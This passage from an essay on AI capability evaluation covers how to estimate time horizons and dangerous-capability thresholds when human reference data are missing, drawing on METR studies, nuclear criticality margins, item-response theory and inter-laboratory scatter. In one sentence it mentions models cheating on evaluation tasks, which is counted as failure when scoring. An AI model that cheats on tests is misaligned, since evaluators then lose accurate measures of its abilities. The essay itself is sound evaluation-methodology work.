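If people have completed the shorter tasks, an evaluator can work out how success falls with task length and extend the trend to longer tasks, assuming it continues.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested the assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models by estimating from the data how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. The relation is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An evaluator who had human times only for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes would conclude that task length hardly matters, and would badly overestimate how well models do on day-long tasks.

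Extrapolation is even less reliable when the evaluator has to assume the slope. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons for other benchmarks, some of which publish only an overall score. For those, the paper uses the average slope from METR's own tasks, where each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. Suppose a model scores 90% on a benchmark of one-hour tasks. With that slope, its horizon is about 13 hours. The horizon would be under 5 hours if each doubling multiplied the odds of failure by 2.7, and about 160 hours if the factor were 1.35.

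For benchmarks with more detailed results, METR has a rule for when not to give a number. It leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, each doubling of human time raises the odds of failure by less than a factor of 1.28. A rule like this is worth copying because it lets evaluators settle in advance when human time predicts failure too weakly to be used.

A trend measured on test tasks can also fail to hold for ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which would put the 50% horizon for that work at only a few hours. The commentary *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites such figures as evidence that extrapolated horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real research.

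The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain because OpenAI also estimated the human hours. The kind of work matters too, since OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Two evaluators who sampled different kinds of work could therefore get very different horizons and both could be right about the work they sampled.

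### How nuclear engineers limit extrapolation

Nuclear engineers have long had to judge arrangements they can't safely test. For example, a self-sustaining chain reaction must never start in a store for uranium or plutonium. A chain reaction sustains itself if *k*, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous generation, reaches 1.

Engineers calculate *k* with a computer program, and check the program against *benchmark experiments*, in which laboratories brought real assemblies to a *k* of almost exactly 1 under controlled conditions. If the program gives 0.995 on average for these assemblies, it reads 0.005 too low. The highest calculated value that engineers will accept for a new store is then

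1 − bias − uncertainty of the bias − safety margin.

With an uncertainty of 0.010 and a commonly used safety margin of 0.05, the limit is 0.935. If the program instead gave results that were too high, engineers would not normally raise the limit.

This limit applies only to stores that resemble the experiments in fuel, geometry, surrounding materials and neutron energy. For a store slightly outside that range, engineers may extend the trend but subtract a further margin. If that margin is 0.02, the limit falls to 0.915, so a calculated *k* of 0.925 would be acceptable only for a store inside the range. For a store far outside the range, engineers need new experiments or a design that is safe without relying on the calculation.

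In the time-horizon test, the tasks with measured human times correspond to the benchmark experiments. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Under the nuclear standard, the range would arguably end at about eight hours, because METR had timed people on only five longer tasks. Beyond that, an evaluator could still report a horizon, but would have to widen the interval by an amount fixed in advance.

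Choosing that amount is harder for AI evaluators than for nuclear engineers. The physics of neutrons is the same inside and outside the range of the experiments, so engineers can calculate how closely a new store resembles the old assemblies. No comparable theory explains why some tasks are harder for AI than others. An evaluator's extra margin would therefore be mostly judgement, and the flat stretch that Fithian found shows how easily that judgement could be wrong.

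### Letting the models' results set the difficulty

Another substitute is to infer how hard each question is from which models get it right. In the simplest version of *item-response theory*, a method from educational testing, the chance that a model answers correctly is

1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)),

where *a* is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. This works without any human data, so it seems to solve the problem.

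Fitting an item response model to the AI systems' results can't show where human experts would be on the ability scale. The results determine only the differences between abilities and difficulties, since adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the model's predictions unchanged. To place human experts on the scale, the evaluator needs people to answer at least some of the questions.

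Even then, the evaluator has to assume that questions of equal difficulty for models are equally difficult for people. Suppose two virology questions are equally hard for models, one because it requires a long calculation and the other because it requires reading a blurred picture. Virologists may find the second much easier. If they answered only questions of the first kind, the statistical model would predict too low a score for them on the second. NIST found only a weak relationship between the writers' difficulty labels and the models' results, which is a reason to be cautious about this assumption.

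The method is also least informative about the hardest questions. If no model has solved a question, a very high difficulty and an even higher one fit the results about equally well, so the evaluator learns only that the question is harder than some level. Questions that models have seen in training look easier than they are.

### Asking experts for an estimate

Experts can estimate the missing value directly, as METR does for its long tasks. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel out across tasks. With errors as large as METR found, the typical length of the 26 unmeasured long tasks would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 at 95% confidence, even though single estimates are often wrong by a factor of 3 or more.

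Averaging estimates doesn't remove an error that all the estimators share. If everyone estimating how long a task takes imagines a specialist who already knows the software, all the estimates will be too short. Before the trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, both the planners and the forecasters overestimated how many people in the internet-only group would finish the core tasks.

The measured accuracy of experts' estimates also may not apply to tasks that nobody has completed. METR could check an estimate only if someone later completed the task. It uses estimates for the rest, either because nobody tried them or because everyone who tried failed. If several skilled people failed a task, its difficulty is probably easy to misjudge. The factor of 4 therefore comes from tasks that may be easier to estimate than the ones it would be applied to.

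### When several evaluators agree

If several teams test the same model, the evaluator can use their average as a reference, as laboratories do when no certified value exists. This assumes that the teams' errors are independent and that each team knows how large its own errors are.

The second assumption often fails, and the evaluator can detect this from the results. Suppose five institutes give a model scores of 40%, 44%, 47%, 52% and 57%, each with a standard uncertainty of 3 points. The average is 48%. To test whether the scatter fits the stated uncertainties, the evaluator divides each institute's distance from the average by 3, squares the results and adds them up. The total is 19.8. If the stated uncertainties were right, the total would be about 4 on average and would reach 19.8 less than once in 1,000 comparisons.

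The institutes must therefore have errors they didn't count. Statisticians call this *excess scatter*, or dark uncertainty. The scores have a standard deviation of 6.7 points, so the uncounted errors contribute about √(6.7² − 3²), or 6 points. An interval based on the stated uncertainties would run from 45.4% to 50.6%, but one based on the actual scatter, with the t-distribution for five results, runs from 39.7% to 56.3%.

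The international network of AI institutes has met the same difficulty. In its first joint test, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the results. In 2025, members compared tests in several languages and tests of AI agents. The language tests showed that automated graders still needed human checks. The network ran these exercises mainly to improve its methods, so they don't provide a consensus value for any dangerous capability.

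Using the same prompts, tools and grader at every institute would reduce the scatter and make results easier to reproduce, but it would also make agreement weaker evidence of accuracy. If the common set-up lacked a tool that would raise the score by 8 points, every institute's result would be 8 points too low. The differences between institutes would stay the same, so the test for excess scatter would not detect the error.

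If each institute's result has an independent error of 3 points and all share a further uncertainty of 5 points, the average of five results has a standard uncertainty of √(3²/5 + 5²), or 5.2 points. With a hundred institutes, it would still be 5.0. The scatter between results reflects only the independent errors, so learning about the shared uncertainty requires at least some institutes to use a deliberately different method.

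Estimates can agree for a similar reason. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's attempt to estimate how much human effort it takes to speed up the training of a small language model. METR interviewed two leading contributors to a public speed contest and asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% speedup, but METR calls the figure very uncertain.

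An AI model's estimate of how long the work took could agree with the contributors' own estimates, and both could be too low, because each may miss time spent on ideas that didn't work. The contributors said most of their time had gone into such ideas. These may leave few records for the model to find, and people may not remember how long they spent on each.

### What the evidence can still support

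Without a measured reference, an evaluator can still set bounds on a model's capability. In January's results, GPT-5 had a horizon of 3.6 hours, with an interval from 2 to 8. Suppose the danger threshold is a horizon of 40 hours, a working week. The upper end of the interval is a fifth of that, so the conclusion that GPT-5 is under the threshold holds unless the human times are too short by more than a factor of 5. The same argument fails for Opus 4.6, because its interval extends to 66 hours, which is over the threshold even if the human times are correct.

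A lower bound requires less evidence than a point estimate. METR reported the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours, which indicates that the model is beyond most of the test but not how far beyond.

Rankings are often more reliable than the values they are based on. When METR expanded its set of tasks in January, the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. But the seven models for which METR lists both old and new values stayed in the same order. This is only a partial check, since the old and new sets share many tasks. If all the models attempt the same tasks, an evaluator can also rank them by their scores, without using human times.

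Evaluators can measure change over time if the reference is wrong by the same factor for every task. If every estimated human time is twice the true value, every horizon is also doubled, but the growth rate is still right. If only the long tasks have inflated times, growth looks too fast. Suppose a model's horizon appears to rise from 1 hour to 16 hours in a year, but the long tasks really take half as long as estimated. The true horizon has risen to 8 hours, so it has doubled three times instead of four, and the doubling time is four months instead of three.

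Changing the tasks can also change the estimated trend. When METR expanded its task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. OpenAI reports that its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. This is good evidence of improvement if the mix of tasks and the method of estimating their length stayed the same.

*Conditional claims* state the assumption along with the result. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol has a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and the human times are right. Evaluators can make such a claim more useful by also reporting how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the decision.

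Without a measured reference, evaluators can't claim that a model agrees with experts to within a tolerance. An equivalence test has to rule out a large difference, and the difference could be anything that the error in the substitute reference allows. Evaluators also can't calculate the validation uncertainty used to compare predictions with outcomes, because one of its terms is the uncertainty of the measurement.

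Evaluators also cannot state a numerical error rate for the verdict. Suppose the 38% in the running example is a panel's guess at the experts' average, and the evaluator uses the non-inferiority test with a tolerance of 15 points. The evaluator can calculate only the model's uncertainty, which is 3.5 points. The table shows how often the test would clear a model that is truly 15 points above the experts.

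| Experts' true average | Error in the panel's guess | Chance of clearing the model |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | none | 5% |
| 33% | 5 points too high | 41% |
| 28% | 10 points too high | 89% |

The evaluator would report a 5% error rate in all three cases. If past guesses by similar panels had been within a few points of measured averages, the evaluator could include that spread in the uncertainty. But this would again assume that the new test is like the ones that have measured averages.

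### Deciding without a claim of agreement

One objection is that this standard would block most decisions, because few dangerous capabilities have a measured reference and some never will. Developers release new models every few months and can't wait. If evaluators keep answering that nothing has been shown, companies may stop asking them.

But a developer doesn't need to claim agreement to make a decision. It can add safeguards because it can't rule out that a model is over the threshold, and say that this is why. Anthropic did this when it assumed that Mythos 5 had reached the lower of its two levels for biological and chemical weapons. Such a decision depends on which mistake is worse, so it doesn't require measuring how the model compares with experts.

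If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the earlier decision rule restricts the model unless the probability that it exceeds the tolerance is below 4.8%. Without a measured reference, the developer may be able to say only that this probability is between, for instance, 1% and 30%. The missing reference wouldn't matter if the whole range were below 4.8%. Because this range extends above 4.8%, a cautious developer uses the upper end and restricts the model.

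Critics can reply that precaution is expensive and too easy to invoke. Someone can always imagine a reference low enough for the model to exceed, and a developer who always assumed the worst case would restrict nearly everything. This criticism is fair when precaution has no limits, so the developer should have to state which reference values it considers plausible and why, and which measurement would allow it to lift the restriction.

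That measurement is sometimes affordable. Timing three people on each of METR's 26 unmeasured long tasks would take about 1,250 hours if the tasks averaged 16 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for the speed contest, this would cost about $190,000, or more if people who failed had to be replaced. That is small compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model. For work with dangerous pathogens, direct measurement would be unacceptable at any budget, so the restriction might have to stay until harmless laboratory tasks provide a good enough bound.
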